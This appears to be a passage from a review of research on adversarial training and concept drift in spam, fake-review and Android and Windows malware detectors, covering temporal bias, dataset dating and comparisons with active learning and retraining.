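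In principle, an audit could be used to estimate γ, because γ and the weights determine how far a customer moves the prediction towards the target. Suppose honest details would give a prediction of $10,000, the customer wants $9,700, and the submitted details give $9,900. The customer has moved the prediction a third of the way to the target, so γ is twice the squared length of the weights. But if the customer only wanted $9,900, the same predictions give γ = 0, and manipulation appears to carry no penalty. The estimate therefore depends heavily on the customer's aim, which Bishop and colleagues admit the learner often can't know. The meta-review from NeurIPS (2020), which published the paper, also raised the concern that the paper's setting was fairly narrow.

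### Evasion and ordinary drift

Data also change for reasons unrelated to evasion. *DRMD* (2025), a paper on malware detection, points out that developers keep adding features to legitimate apps while malware authors imitate those apps, and both make an old detector less accurate. *Counteracting Concept Drift by Learning with Future Malware Predictions* (Bošanský, Hospodková and colleagues, 2024) gives three reasons why changes in malware might be predictable. A family that is spreading fast will probably keep spreading, and malware authors copy each other's techniques. They also alter files that antivirus programs detect, which is the only one of the three that adversarial training simulates.

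Ordinary drift can make adversarial training look successful. In the example with suspicion scores, a learner who expects spam to move down by 1 sets the cut-off at 1.5 instead of 2. Suppose spam never moves, but the average score of legitimate mail falls from 0 to −1. The best cut-off is then also 1.5, so the learner's filter beats the baseline even though spammers changed nothing.

The Amazon results raise this doubt in practice. In the 2025 experiments, the ordinary classifier did not steadily decline on the Amazon data, which may mean that fake reviewers adapted little. (In 2024, Benfield and colleagues used word lists and found a gradual decline after a poor first year, so the apparent drift depends partly on how the classifier represents text.) Yet the constrained model beat the baseline every year. If fake reviewers hardly adapted, most of that gain must come from something else, such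 as picking the best classifier for each year or giving extra weight to fake reviews.

The gain on TREC is small in the early years and larger later, which fits either gradual evasion or gradual change in legitimate mail. Testing the old classifier on new legitimate mail with old spam, and then on old legitimate mail with new spam, could begin to separate the two explanations. If most of the extra errors appear in the first test, evasion is not the main cause. Changes in spam are harder to interpret, but evasion should lower spam scores more under the filter that spammers faced than under one they never faced. These tests need genuine dates, which much of the TREC spam lacks.

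### Splitting malware data by time

Research on malware shows that the split between training and test data can matter a lot. In *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) argued that two kinds of bias had inflated published F1 scores of up to 0.99 for Android malware detectors.

Temporal bias arises when the training data contain information from the future. A random split can put variants of the same malware family in both the training and test sets, so the detector is trained on close relatives of the malware it is supposed to discover. Spatial bias arises when the test data contain an unrealistic share of malware. A detector that catches 90% of malware and wrongly flags 5% of legitimate apps has an F1 of 0.92 when 50% of the apps are malware, but 0.77 when 10% are malware.

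The extended version of *TESSERACT* (Kan, McFadden and colleagues, 2024) used 259,230 apps, about 10% of them malware, with apps from 2014 for training and apps from 2015 to 2018 for testing. It found that well-known detectors can perform up to 50% worse once both biases are removed.

The date of the split also affects measured accuracy. *AndroTruth* (2025) tests two methods of sorting malware into families, training on samples from before a given year and testing on later ones. When the split moved from 2020 to 2022, one method's accuracy rose from 11.5% to 29.9% and the other's from about 3% to 75.6%. Later splits also leave more data for training, which may explain some of the improvement.

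A test can be unreliable even when the data are in chronological order. In *Beyond the TESSERACT*, Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) compared two Android collections that both follow the earlier rules and cover 2014 to 2018. Five detectors did consistently better on one than on the other. The collections differed in their app markets, the kind of date they used, and how many antivirus programs had to flag an app before it counted as malware. Chow and colleagues also warn of "temporal luck", when a single split happens to suit a detector. They found that 95% of the data sets they surveyed broke at least three of their recommendations.

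Chow and colleagues' work on dates is especially relevant to TREC. Attackers can change the date stored in an app's code, and Android's development tools have removed it by default since 2016. The date when someone first submitted an app to VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, is not a safe substitute, because for malware in 2023 those dates matched the Google Play upload dates no better than random later dates did. Chow and colleagues recommend using the date the market published the app. The equivalent for email would be the date the message arrived.

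Larger time-ordered collections are now available. *McNdroid* (2026) has 858,859 Android samples from 1,354 malware families, split so that models can be trained on earlier samples and tested on later ones.

### Adversarial training against natural drift

The best recent evidence on whether adversarial training prepares a detector for natural drift comes from malware, and the gains are small. *REPLICANT* describes tests of seven Android detectors, using two different training years so that the results depend less on the choice of year. Adversarial training lowered the average F1 (out of 100) in the first month from 80.4 to 74.8, but raised the average over three years from 26.7 to 29.5.

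Regular updates helped much more. In active learning, the detector selects the apps it is least sure about, and people label them for retraining. The tests used 400 such apps a month. The last column shows the success rate of a fixed attack developed in the training period.

| Treatment | F1 over three years | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7 | 99.9% |
| Adversarial training | 29.5 | 0.1% |
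| Active learning | 49.8 | 98.2% |
| Adversarial training, then active learning | 47.9 | 19.4% |
| Active learning with new adversarial examples each month | 49.0 | 0.6% |

*REPLICANT* calls adaptation to drift and resistance to attack "largely orthogonal". Active learning left the detectors almost as easy to evade as before. Adversarial training stopped the attack but did little to help them keep up with drift.

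The 2.8-point gain in the second row also varied a lot between detectors. Four improved over the three years, including a random forest that went from 23.5 to 31.8, and three got slightly worse. The paper attributes the average gain to the new malware variants in the training data. But the larger malware class alone could have made the detectors flag more apps, which would help when drift causes them to miss most malware. Training on extra copies of the original malware would show how much of the gain comes from the larger class.

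Bošanský and colleagues ran a better-controlled test on Windows files. They kept malware at half of each training batch and set each detector's cut-off to give the same false-alarm rate on validation data. Their baseline was an ordinary detector retrained for every test period. They tested on the public Ember collection, using the month after each three-month training period. They also tested on files from the antivirus company Avast, using the week after each four-week training period.

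On the full data, adversarial training made little difference. A further test used the 21 malware families in each collection that changed most over time, and a quarter of the malware in each batch was replaced with one of three alternatives. The table shows the average change in the share of malware detected, in percentage points, compared with ordinary retraining.

| Replacement malware | Ember | Avast |
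|---|---|---|
| Adversarial examples | −0.6 | +0.6 |
| Predictions from past changes | +1.3 | +3.2 |
| Real malware from the test period | +5.9 | +7.0 |

The last row is impossible in practice, but it shows how much perfect prediction could have gained. Adversarial examples achieved almost none of that gain. For the middle row, Bošanský and colleagues trained neural networks to learn how each family had changed from one period to the next, then applied those changes to current malware. This method comes closer to learning typical manipulation from data than the verified-data method, although it needs dated samples with family labels. It also captures all three kinds of predictable change, while adversarial examples capture only evasion.

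Better-chosen settings might still help. The one-step attack moved each feature by 0.1 or 1 standard deviation, depending on the collection, which adds up to a large change across thousands of features. With the other attack tested, larger steps always gave worse results on future data. Smaller steps might have done better, as they did for Kireev and colleagues.

Two earlier studies that Bošanský and colleagues cite found much larger benefits on spam. In one, the F1 of ordinary classifiers fell by up to 17% over time, compared with 7% for adversarially trained ones. In the other, a simple probabilistic filter's accuracy fell from 97% to 75% over four years, while a linear classifier trained against a simulated adversary stayed above 95%. The second study changed the type of classifier as well as the training, so adversarial training may explain only part of the difference.

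Bošanský and colleagues stress that adversarial training should have to beat a regularly retrained detector, because that is what a company would otherwise use. Benfield and colleagues trained their baseline only once, so even with fairly chosen settings, beating it would not show that adversarial training does better than retraining an ordinary filter each year.
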